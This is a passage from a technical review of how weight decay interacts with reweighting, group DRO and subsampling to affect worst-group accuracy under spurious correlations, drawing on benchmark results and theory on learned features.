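Memorisation thus acts as a ridge penalty of 0.1, as the non-linear remainder does in Theorem 2. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the weights approach 0.60 on the spurious feature and 0.28 on the core feature. These match the maximum-margin classifier's weights because every example lies exactly at a margin of 1. When some examples exceed the margin, the two solutions differ because squared loss also penalises scores that are too large.

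The noise in the core feature matters more. The spurious weight is 2.1 times the core weight at $\lambda = 0$ and falls towards 1.3 times as $\lambda$ grows, because the core feature is noisier. If the core feature instead agreed with the label on all 100 examples, the ratio would start at 0.17 and rise towards 0.8, as in the two-feature table. Whether a stronger penalty raises or lowers relative reliance on the spurious feature therefore depends on this noise. Under ERM, neither change affects the classifier's decisions in this example, because the ratio never crosses 1. In the noisy case it stays above 1, so the classifier gets every new minority example wrong at every $\lambda$. This is consistent with the simulation in which a strong penalty without reweighting brought no improvement.

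Reweighting changes the outcome if the penalty is strong enough. Give the 10 minority examples a factor of $u = 9$, so that both groups have equal total weight. After the noise vectors have absorbed their share, the squared residual of an example counts in proportion to

$$\frac{u}{10u + 100\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.01$, a minority example counts 1.09 times as much as a majority example, and the classifier still follows the background. At $\lambda = 1$, it counts 5.2 times as much, and the spurious weight drops to 0.37 of the core weight. Expected accuracy on new minority examples rises from 0% to 80%, while average in-distribution accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

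## Benchmark experiments: weight decay and accuracy on the worst group

In the 100-example case, a strong penalty helped the minority only when the loss gave minority examples more weight. Most of the benchmark experiments follow the same pattern. A stronger penalty usually didn't improve worst-group accuracy under ERM, and sometimes lowered it a lot, but under reweighting or group DRO it often raised worst-group accuracy and modestly reduced average accuracy.

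### The same penalty under two objectives

In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They compared the default weight decay of $\lambda = 0.0001$ with strong weight decay of $\lambda = 1.0$ on Waterbirds and $\lambda = 0.1$ on CelebA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Objective | Penalty | Average, test | Worst group, test | Worst group, training |
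|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | default | 97.3 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | strong | 95.7 | 21.3 | 35.7 |
| Waterbirds | group DRO | default | 97.4 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Waterbirds | group DRO | strong | 96.6 | 84.6 | 97.5 |
| CelebA | ERM | default | 94.8 | 41.1 | 99.9 |
| CelebA | ERM | strong | 95.8 | 37.8 | 40.4 |
| CelebA | group DRO | default | 94.7 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| CelebA | group DRO | strong | 93.5 | 86.7 | 93.4 |

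On CelebA, group DRO with default weight decay did no better on the worst group than ERM with the same weight decay, and ERM with strong weight decay did slightly worse. Combining group DRO with strong weight decay raised worst-group accuracy by 45.6 points.

On Waterbirds, group DRO gained 16.9 points at the default penalty, and the strong penalty added another 7.7. The first gain is surprising because both default networks fitted every training image, and any fit with zero loss minimises both objectives. But group DRO reweights the groups during training, which may have led the optimiser to a different fit.

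With ERM on CelebA, the strong penalty raised average test accuracy by a point but lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.3 points. An engineer who tuned the penalty in the usual way, by looking only at average accuracy, would therefore choose the strong penalty.

### Which group the network gives up

The strong penalty narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy in the worst group, as the memorisation argument predicts. Under ERM the gap shrank from 40.0 points to 14.4 on Waterbirds and from 58.8 to 2.6 on CelebA, but this was because training accuracy fell more than test accuracy did. Under group DRO on CelebA the gap shrank from 58.9 points to 6.7 while training accuracy stayed above 93%, so most of the narrowing came from higher test accuracy.

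The objective makes this difference because it determines which examples the network gets wrong once it can no longer fit them all. Under ERM on Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7%, which means the network correctly classified 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds. Getting all 56 wrong rather than right would lower average training accuracy by only 1.2 points. The group made up one in 86 training images but about three in ten of the network's roughly 115 training errors.

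Under reweighting, the same 56 images carry a quarter of the total weight, so failing to fit them adds a lot to the training loss. Group DRO has the same effect. Both methods leave the penalty's effect on memorisation unchanged, but they change which groups lose accuracy because of it.

Group DRO can help even when its groups are not exactly right. In a further CelebA experiment with the strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender label and gave group DRO a related one, whether the person wore lipstick. They also added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it was trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

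### Early stopping and the learning rate

A network trained only briefly also fails to fit all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the default settings but stopped the image networks after one epoch (one pass through the data). For MultiNLI they used BERT, a pretrained language model, and stopped after three epochs instead of 20. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

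| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Early stopping had a similar effect to the strong penalty. Under ERM on the image data, its worst-group accuracy was even lower. Under group DRO, its worst-group accuracy was 1.4 to 1.6 points higher than with the strong penalty, but its average accuracy was 1.7 to 3.4 points lower.

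On MultiNLI, early stopping raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues also tried seven L2 penalty strengths between 0.01 and 10 on BERT, but each gave a worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than that with no penalty. They do not explain why. The result at least shows that an L2 penalty is not interchangeable with other ways of preventing a perfect fit.

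The similarity on the image data makes it unclear what the penalty itself contributed. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, so shrinking a layer's weights leaves its output unchanged, but a step of a given size then changes the weights' direction more. Sagawa and colleagues therefore cut the learning rate a hundredfold when they applied the strong penalty on Waterbirds.

The default networks trained for 300 epochs on Waterbirds. If the strongly penalised networks did too, their learning rate summed over all training steps equals that of only three epochs at the default rate. The strong-penalty run may therefore have partly amounted to early stopping. Training a network with the default penalty and the low learning rate would have shown whether this was the case, but the study always paired each penalty with its own learning rate.

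### Sweeps over model size and penalty strength

Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment in their 2020 follow-up study. They applied the random-units regression from their simulation to Waterbirds, using image features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 as inputs and between 1 and 10,000 random units. They solved each regression to convergence with a standard solver that does not need a hand-set learning rate, so they could change the penalty alone.

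For CelebA, they trained all the layers of a smaller network, ResNet-10, and varied its width from 1 to 96. Here the learning rate did change with the penalty. They averaged the errors over the last ten epochs because worst-group error fluctuated between epochs.

With reweighting and little or no penalty, larger models had a lower average error but a higher worst-group error.

| Dataset | Best model for the worst group | Its worst-group training error | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of models that fit all training data |
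|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | above 60% for the large networks |
| Waterbirds | 90 random units | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

On both datasets, the best model was too small to fit the training data. The large models failed most often on the smallest group (blond men in one dataset, waterbirds on land backgrounds in the other), although they had fitted every training example in that group.

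Under ERM, model size made little difference to error on the worst group, which stayed above 50% on CelebA and near 44% on Waterbirds for both small and large models. Average error was lowest in very large models, at 4.6% and 4.2% respectively. A small model limits memorisation in the same way as strong weight decay, and under ERM it helps the minority groups no more than weight decay does.

Sagawa and colleagues then fixed the Waterbirds model at 10,000 random units and varied $\lambda$ from $10^{-9}$ to 100. What the penalty did depended on the training method:

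- Under ERM, worst-group error was high at every strength.
- Under reweighting, worst-group error was lowest at a strong penalty that kept the model from fitting all the training data. Average error was lowest with almost no penalty.
- After subsampling, worst-group error was fairly low at most strengths.

The reweighted result is the cleanest evidence that an L2 penalty can help a minority group. The learning rate and the length of training cannot explain it, and neither can a change in the learned features, because the features were fixed and the penalty acted only on the final layer. There was also a trade-off, since the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the worst group did not give the highest average accuracy.

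When Sagawa and colleagues varied model size and penalty together, the penalty had only a modest effect on small models. This fits the memorisation account, since small models have little capacity to memorise and so the penalty has little memorisation to prevent. In large reweighted models, worst-group error fell as $\lambda$ grew, up to a point. As the models grew, the error levelled off at different values for different penalties, although Sagawa and colleagues caution that these values might have converged in still larger models.

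On CelebA, a penalty of 0.1 also lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted networks, but a small network still did best. On Waterbirds, the same penalty was enough for larger models to do better, at least over the sizes tested, and at $\lambda = 10$ they seemed to have a clear advantage. Sagawa and colleagues did not run the full range of penalties on CelebA because each one would have needed a newly tuned learning rate. It is therefore unclear whether a stronger penalty would have removed the large networks' disadvantage on CelebA, or whether fully trained networks behave differently from a regression on fixed features.

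### Subsampling

Subsampling, which discards examples until all groups are the same size, lowers worst-group error without strong weight decay. It leaves 3.4% of the training data on CelebA and 4.6% (224 images) on Waterbirds.

Despite this loss, a large CelebA network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted small network. Their average errors were similar, at 11.1% and 11.3%. After subsampling, larger models did better than smaller ones both on average and on the worst group, which reverses the trend under reweighting.

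The maximum-margin theory predicts this contrast, because subsampling lowers the cost of using a noisy core feature and reweighting does not.

Subsampling lowers average accuracy. On CelebA, the large ERM network had an average error of 4.6%, less than half that of the subsampled network. Strongly penalised group DRO did better than subsampling in the 2019 study, with errors of 6.5% on average and 13.3% in the worst group. However, that network was a pretrained ResNet-50, so the comparison does not show that group DRO beats subsampling under the same conditions.

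Byrd and Lipton had already seen a similar contrast between classes. When they removed some of the cat or dog pictures from a training set, the network assigned more test images to the larger class. Giving the smaller class more weight in the loss did not correct this.

### How strong the penalty must be before reweighting has an effect

In their main experiment, Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network for 1,000 epochs on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. By the end of training, the share of test images that the network labelled "dog" no longer varied with the class weights.

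The effect of reweighting began to fade only well after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. When BERT was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Reweighting can therefore matter in practice even without weight decay, because training stops early. The effect still faded when 5% of the training images were mislabelled, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

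Byrd and Lipton found that class weights kept some of their influence after 1,000 epochs with an L2 penalty of 0.001, the only strength they tested. They measured how many images the network assigned to each class, not its accuracy on a minority group.

Byrd and Lipton's penalty of 0.001 shrank the weights at about the same rate as the penalty of 1.0 that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds. Byrd and Lipton used a learning rate of 0.1, so each step removed a fraction of $0.1 \times 0.001$, or a ten-thousandth, of each weight. Sagawa and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 with a momentum of 0.9, which carries each step over into later ones and in effect multiplies it by ten, so each step also removed about a ten-thousandth.

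At the default Waterbirds setting, weight decay removes only about a millionth of each weight per step. Over 300 epochs, or about 11,000 steps, decay alone would shrink the weights by one or two per cent at the default setting and by two thirds or more at the strong setting. The default penalty therefore had little effect, which helps to explain why the networks could memorise the training data so easily.

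However, a student replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), finds that an L2 penalty restores some of the effect of weighting only when the training data are balanced. The imbalance was between classes, not between groups defined by a spurious feature, but the result is still a reason for caution because people use reweighting to handle unbalanced data.

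Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) address the question of strength theoretically in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. They consider every method that multiplies each example's loss by a weight, even if the weights change during training. This class includes ERM, reweighting and group DRO.

Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more weights than examples. Whatever the example weights are, each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weight vector, so the total change from the starting point $w_0$ is also such a combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits all the labels. Every method that takes these steps from $w_0$ and reaches zero training loss therefore ends at the same weight vector.

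Now add a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w - w_0\|^2$ and hold the example weights $q_i$ fixed, with a sum of 1. Let $X$ have one row per example, let $f_0$ contain the model's initial outputs, and put the $q_i$ on the diagonal of $Q$. The solution that Zhai and colleagues give can be rearranged as

$$w - w_0 = X^\top\big(XX^\top + \mu Q^{-1}\big)^{-1}(y - f_0).$$

The example weights appear only in the term $\mu Q^{-1}$, so they drop out when $\mu = 0$. When $\mu > 0$, each example has its own effective penalty $\mu/q_i$, which is smaller for examples with larger weights.

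Suppose all inputs have length 1 and are orthogonal, so that the model can fit each example only by memorising it. Training then leaves a fraction $\mu/(q_i + \mu)$ of the initial error on example $i$. With group sizes like those of Waterbirds, reweighting sets $q_i$ to $1/224$ for each of the 56 waterbirds over land and to about $1/14{,}000$ for each of the roughly 3,500 landbirds over land.

| $\mu$ | Error left on a waterbird over land | Error left on a landbird over land |
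|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.002% | 0.14% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.2% | 12% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 2% | 58% |

At $\mu = 10^{-7}$ the model fits both groups almost perfectly, and the weights make no practical difference. They begin to matter when $\mu$ is large enough that the model noticeably misfits the majority.

Zhai and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. If a penalised, reweighted network reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$, its output on any input of length at most 1 differs from that of unpenalised ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the width grows. A penalty therefore has little effect on the network's outputs if the training loss still gets close to zero.

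They illustrated the result with a linear model trained on six handwritten digits (five zeros and a one). At $\mu = 0.1$, ERM, reweighting and group DRO converged to the same weights. At $\mu = 10$, the training loss stayed above zero and the three solutions differed.

Their result for the logistic loss is weaker. It guarantees the same decision as the maximum-margin classifier only on inputs where that classifier's score exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ln(1/2\varepsilon)}$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers this threshold by only about a third. A penalty could therefore change many decisions while the training loss is still low.

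Zhai and colleagues conclude that the penalty must "significantly lower the training performance" before reweighting can differ from ERM. On Waterbirds, training accuracy fell only slightly, and the strongly penalised group DRO network still classified 99.1% of the training images correctly overall and 97.5% in its worst group. Training loss is a better measure of the reduction because it can rise considerably before any prediction changes.

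The theory also differs from the benchmarks in its penalty, which pulls the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero. It gives only a necessary condition for reweighting to improve on ERM. A penalty strong enough to make the two differ may make reweighting better or worse than ERM.

### Choosing the penalty with group labels

Since theory does not give the right strength of weight decay, researchers choose it by trial on validation data. If they choose it by worst-group accuracy, they need group labels for every validation example, and part of any reported gain may come from this selection rather than from the training method.

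With the 2019 study, we can partly separate the two. On each image dataset, Sagawa and colleagues tried the same three penalties with ERM, reweighting and group DRO, and picked the penalty and stopping time with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. On MultiNLI they chose only the stopping time. For group DRO they also tuned the group adjustment. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

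| Dataset | ERM, default settings | ERM, selected | Reweighting, selected | Group DRO, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Selection using group labels raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 0.7 to 6.7 points, and the selected results had standard deviations of 1.6 to 3.7 points. Using the group labels in training as well added far more on the image data, 24 to 41 points. The selected group DRO models had lower average accuracy than the selected ERM models, by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

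The selection criterion matters more when the search covers more settings. In the CelebA experiments of Puli and colleagues, selecting settings with group labels instead of class labels raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by another 15 points. Their best ERM run used a large weight decay and a large learning rate. It is the main possible exception to the rule that ERM does not benefit from strong weight decay, although the learning rate may be responsible.

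Reweighting did worse than ERM on MultiNLI even after selection. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Choosing different fixed weights might not solve this. They prove that suitable weights always exist for convex losses, under mild conditions. For non-convex losses, they construct a case with two data points in which group DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average of the losses gives a worst loss of 1.0.

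Methods that infer the groups also depend on selection. Just Train Twice trains a first network, then runs a second round of training with more weight on the training examples the first network misclassified, which it treats as the minority. It needs no group labels for training, but Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* that such methods rely on group-labelled validation data to decide when to infer the groups and how much extra weight to give.

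They report worst-group accuracies for Just Train Twice of 83.1% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA, which are 11.4 and 6.3 points higher than Puli and colleagues report for the same method. Their figure for ERM on CelebA, 47.7%, is 25 points lower than that of Puli and colleagues. These differences between two studies of the same method are as large as many of the gains that papers report for new methods, so comparisons of weight decay settings are convincing only within a single study.

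Yang and colleagues reduced the need for tuning by clustering the network's outputs after the first epoch or two, when examples with and without the usual spurious feature are easy to tell apart. They then sampled the smaller clusters more often. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, slightly above the 89.9% and 88.9% they reported for group DRO with true group labels. They still used group labels to choose the epoch on these benchmarks, but had far fewer candidates to choose from.

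### Cases by outcome

The table groups the effects of a stronger L2 penalty by how the two accuracies changed. The percentages before and after each arrow are the accuracies with the default penalty and the strong one. The entries without figures come from the 2020 sweeps and the BERT experiment.

| Outcome | Training method and model | Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
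| Both fall | ERM, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 97.3 → 95.7 | 60.0 → 21.3 |
| The average gains, the worst group loses | ERM, ResNet-50 | CelebA | 94.8 → 95.8 | 41.1 → 37.8 |
| The worst group gains, the average loses | reweighting, regression on 10,000 random units | Waterbirds | falls | rises, up to a certain strength |
| The worst group gains at little cost | group DRO, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 97.4 → 96.6 | 76.9 → 84.6 |
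| The worst group gains at little cost | group DRO, ResNet-50 | CelebA | 94.7 → 93.5 | 41.1 → 86.7 |
| Little change | reweighting, small models | Waterbirds | similar | similar |
| Little change in the worst group | subsampling, regression on 10,000 random units | Waterbirds | not compared here | similar at most strengths |
| No gain for the worst group | BERT | MultiNLI | not reported | similar or lower |

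## Measurements of the learned features: what weight decay changes inside the network

A network can misclassify waterbirds over land because its features barely describe the bird, or because its final layer gives the bird features too little weight. Worst-group accuracy alone cannot distinguish these causes. The 2020 regression on fixed Waterbirds features tested only the penalty's effect on the final layer. When all layers train, weight decay should also change the features. In theory it leaves fewer of them, but there is little evidence that the remaining ones describe the core feature better.

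### A penalty on whole neurons

A two-layer ReLU network with $K$ hidden neurons and no bias terms computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^K a_k \max(0,\, w_k\cdot x).$$

An L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k (a_k^2 + \|w_k\|^2)$ to the loss. Because $(|a|-\|w\|)^2$ is never negative,

$$\frac{a^2+\|w\|^2}{2} \;\ge\; |a|\,\|w\|,$$

with equality when $|a| = \|w\|$. Multiplying $w_k$ by a positive number and dividing $a_k$ by the same number changes the penalty but not the function. Any neuron can therefore reach equality for free, and at the minimum every neuron does. The penalty then equals

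$$\lambda \sum_k |a_k|\,\|w_k\|.$$

We define the amplitude of neuron $k$ as $|a_k|\|w_k\|$. The solution is sparse because the penalty is proportional to the amplitude, not to its square. A squared penalty flattens near zero, so it shrinks a small weight without removing it. The slope of this penalty is $\lambda$ however small the amplitude is, so a neuron stays at exactly zero if switching it on would lower the loss by less than $\lambda$ per unit of amplitude.

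In *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, Parhi and Nowak (2023) extend the argument to deep networks. They identify the resulting penalty as the group lasso, a standard statistical tool for removing whole groups of coefficients, and trace an early version of the result to 1998.

A network with few neurons does not necessarily use the core feature. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs $x, y = \pm 1$, and the spurious feature is a third input $s = \pm 1$. The lowest-penalty network that outputs $s$ has two neurons with a total amplitude of 2. The lowest-penalty network that outputs the label $xy$ computes $\frac12(|x+y| - |x-y|)$, which takes four neurons and a total amplitude of 2.83. If both features fitted the training labels equally well, the penalty would be lower for the network that used the spurious one.

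### Whether training finds the sparse solution

The derivation describes the minimum of the penalised loss, which training may not reach. According to *PathProx* (2022), gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces the sparse solutions that exist in theory. On small synthetic datasets in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), an algorithm that penalises amplitudes directly produced much sparser networks than AdamW with weight decay.

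Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, worked out when a two-layer ReLU network can be expected to reach the minimum. They divide the space of weights into regions by which neurons are active on which training examples. With weight decay and $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, nearly every region contains a global minimum and no worse local minimum once the width exceeds roughly $\min(n^d, 2^n)$. Without weight decay, a width of about $n/d$ is enough to make bad local minima rare. Weight decay makes the problem harder because many networks fit the data but few do so with the smallest norm.

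Gradient descent needs the exponential width to reach the global minimum reliably, at least when the inputs are orthogonal and the penalty is not too large. In that setting, Boursier and colleagues show that gradient descent with very small steps misses the minimum with probability at least $1 - m2^{-n^*}$, where $m$ is the width and $n^*$ the number of examples in the larger class. With 50 examples in each of two classes, a network with a million neurons has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching it.

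The size of the starting weights also affects the learned features. For one family of datasets, Boursier and colleagues prove that training from very small weights produces a network equivalent to a single neuron, even though a network with two distinct neurons would have a lower penalised loss. The solution is sparse but not minimum-norm, and its sparsity comes mainly from the small starting weights. In an experiment with large starting weights, a network of 100 neurons fitted the data after about 1,000 epochs, but the number of directions its neurons used fell only after about 10 million epochs.

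*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* reports a similar delay. A network of 200 neurons fitted four training points within about 450 epochs, but its neurons were still forming two tight groups long after epoch 16,000. Epochs on such a tiny dataset are not comparable with epochs on Waterbirds, but fine-tuning for 20 or 100 epochs may end well before weight decay has merged a network's neurons.

Realistic networks show some signs of merging. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 developed redundant copies of their features only when training included weight decay.

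### Low rank in deeper networks

The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it passes on to the next layer. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, give a simple reason why weight decay lowers it. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has rank 1, so the gradient from a batch of $B$ examples has rank at most $B$. Each step shrinks the old weights by a fraction $\delta$ and adds one batch gradient. After $k$ steps,

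$$W_{t+k} = (1-\delta)^k\, W_t + (\text{a matrix of rank at most } kB).$$

The first term decays exponentially, so once the norm of the weights has settled, the matrix is within relative error $\varepsilon$ of a matrix with rank at most about $B\ln(2/\varepsilon)/\delta$. For a convolutional layer, this bound is multiplied by the number of image patches to which the layer applies its weights.

The bound is loose. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds runs, $\delta$ was about $10^{-4}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the bound would be about 19,000 even for a batch of one example, far more than the width of any layer in a ResNet-50.

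When Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay, a higher learning rate and smaller batches all lowered the average rank. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected the rank. They describe the effect of low rank on generalisation as marginal. Among networks that fitted all the training data, those with lower rank had higher test accuracy, but they had also been trained with smaller batches, which may improve accuracy for other reasons.

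The proof doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it also applies to a network that classifies by background. In a two-layer linear network that computes $\beta\cdot x$, the weight decay penalty is smallest when every neuron points along $\beta$, which gives the first layer a rank of 1. As the penalty goes to zero, $\beta$ becomes the minimum-norm solution. In the earlier 100-example case with 10 minority examples, that solution has a weight of 0.60 on the spurious feature and 0.28 on the core feature. Weight decay would therefore reduce the network to a single direction that follows the background more than the bird.

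### Last-layer retraining as a measuring tool

Izmailov and colleagues assessed a trained network's features by comparing its worst-group accuracy before and after last-layer retraining. Accuracy before retraining depends on both the features and the final layer, while low accuracy after retraining suggests that the features are poor. They also trained a final layer to predict the spurious feature instead of the label, which measures how easily a linear classifier can read that feature.

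They first used the method to ask why group DRO does better than ERM. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with early stopping for group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM, retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

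Retraining the final layer removed nearly all of group DRO's advantage over ERM. On CelebA, for example, it raised the ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 44.0% to 89.4%. This suggests that group DRO mostly improved how the final layer used the features, rather than the features themselves.

### The weight-decay sweep

Izmailov and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained image networks with ERM at seven strengths of weight decay: 0, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two datasets whose images look less like ordinary photographs. In CXR-14, a set of chest X-rays, the label is a collapsed lung and the spurious feature is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the collapse. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, grouped by world region.

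On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting. After last-layer retraining, however, the network trained without decay had the highest worst-group accuracy. Decay had made the final layer rely less on gender but had not improved the features for hair colour. On Waterbirds, the network trained without decay also did worse before retraining but was close to the best afterwards.

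FMOW was the only one of the four datasets where non-zero weight decay seemed to improve the core features. This is weak evidence about spurious features, because FMOW's groups are regions, some with few training images, and a classifier can do well on all of them without ignoring the region. The test images are also from later years than the training images.

For MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with AdamW and tried much larger weight decay values. The negation-word column gives worst-group accuracy at predicting whether a negation word is present.

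| Weight decay | Worst group | Worst group, retrained | Negation word | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 | 82.3 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 74.6 | 90.1 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 43.0 | 66.0 | 94.4 | 74.5 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 39.9 | 66.0 | 63.5 |
| 30 | 15.2 | 28.9 | 59.3 | 57.0 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 53.0 | 46.4 |

Weight decay at a strength of 1 raised accuracy after retraining by 0.8 points, which may be noise. Compared with no decay, the features at a strength of 3 contained more information about negation words and less about how the two sentences relate, which is the opposite of what the simplicity argument predicts.

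Strong decay probably did this damage by erasing what BERT had learned in pretraining. At the reported learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, decay alone would shrink each weight by about 28% at a decay strength of 1, 62% at 3 and 96% at 10. The results at 10 resemble those of a BERT model that started from random weights, which reached 59.1% on average and 45.4% on the worst group after retraining.

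### Why moderate decay can help ERM

Izmailov and colleagues found gains from weight decay on Waterbirds and CelebA before retraining, whereas in the 2019 study a strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on both datasets. The size of the penalties may explain the difference. Izmailov and colleagues tried values only up to 0.01, while the strong penalty in the 2019 study was 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA.

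The speed of shrinkage does not explain the different results. At its initial learning rate of 0.003, the strongest setting in the sweep removed 0.00003 of each weight per step, compared with 0.00001 in the strongly penalised Waterbirds runs (both before momentum). But $\lambda$ also limits how large the scores can become. Let $v$ be the weights of a final layer with one logistic output and no bias. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the gradient with respect to $v$ is zero. Taking its inner product with $v$ gives

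$$\lambda\|v\|^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{m_i}{1+e^{m_i}},$$

where $m_i$ is the margin of example $i$. The fraction on the right never exceeds 0.28, so $\|v\|$ is at most $0.53/\sqrt\lambda$. This limit is 5.3 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.53 at $\lambda = 1$. For features of a given length, the larger penalty therefore reduces the largest possible margin tenfold.

Under the tighter limit, the network may be unable to fit all groups, so ERM fits the smallest one poorly. Under the looser limit, it can probably still fit the minority, while the penalty reduces the large scores that majority examples get from the background. That would resemble the margin control of Puli and colleagues, but the sweep did not test this explanation. The learning rate may also have contributed, because it changed along with the penalty in the 2019 study but not in the sweep.

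### What the probe can miss

Last-layer retraining needs held-out examples from every group, with group labels. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced set contains at most 532. To reduce noise, Izmailov and colleagues averaged ten fits on different balanced subsets, but they acknowledge that the method may not find the best linear classifier for the features.

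Pretraining is a larger problem. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy with a new final layer, and fine-tuning its feature extractor on the dataset raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network whose pretraining data included many of the same bird species, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Weight decay therefore had little room to improve the features on this dataset, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. MultiNLI left more room, since fine-tuning raised BERT's worst-group accuracy with a retrained final layer from 37.4% to 73.8%.

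The probe also examines only the end of the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier blocks of layers typically help encode the spurious feature, while later blocks lose information about the core feature. A new final layer cannot recover that lost information.

A linear probe can also miss information that remains in the network. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes a network that had learned a language of nested brackets. As training continued with weight decay, the share of variation in nesting depth that a linear probe could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.67, while the share explained by a small neural-network probe stayed at 0.99. Weight decay had changed how the network encoded depth without removing the information. Retrained accuracy could therefore drop because the core feature has become harder to read linearly, even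 if the network still encodes it.

Weight decay has made features easier to read in other networks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), language models pretrained with more weight decay tended to give higher linear-probe accuracy at every layer. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trained small networks to recover hidden variables. With a decay of 1, these variables dominated the leading directions of the features at every width, but without decay they did so less reliably at intermediate widths. Neither result distinguishes core from spurious features. If decay makes both easier to read, the final layer may still rely on the spurious ones.

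### Networks trained without pretraining

Networks trained from random weights have no inherited features. In experiments on their exclusive-or task, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that a two-layer network kept the spurious feature after it had learned the core one, and that separate groups of neurons carried the two. This supports the assumption behind last-layer retraining, stated in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), that ERM has learned both features but the final layer relies too heavily on the spurious one.

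Training choices can still alter the learned features. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained three-layer networks on artificial data with a simple spurious feature and a more complex core feature. After last-layer retraining, the core feature was easier to decode and the spurious feature harder to decode from networks trained with Adam than from those trained with SGD. The comparison varied the optimiser rather than weight decay, but it shows that last-layer retraining can detect changes in the features.

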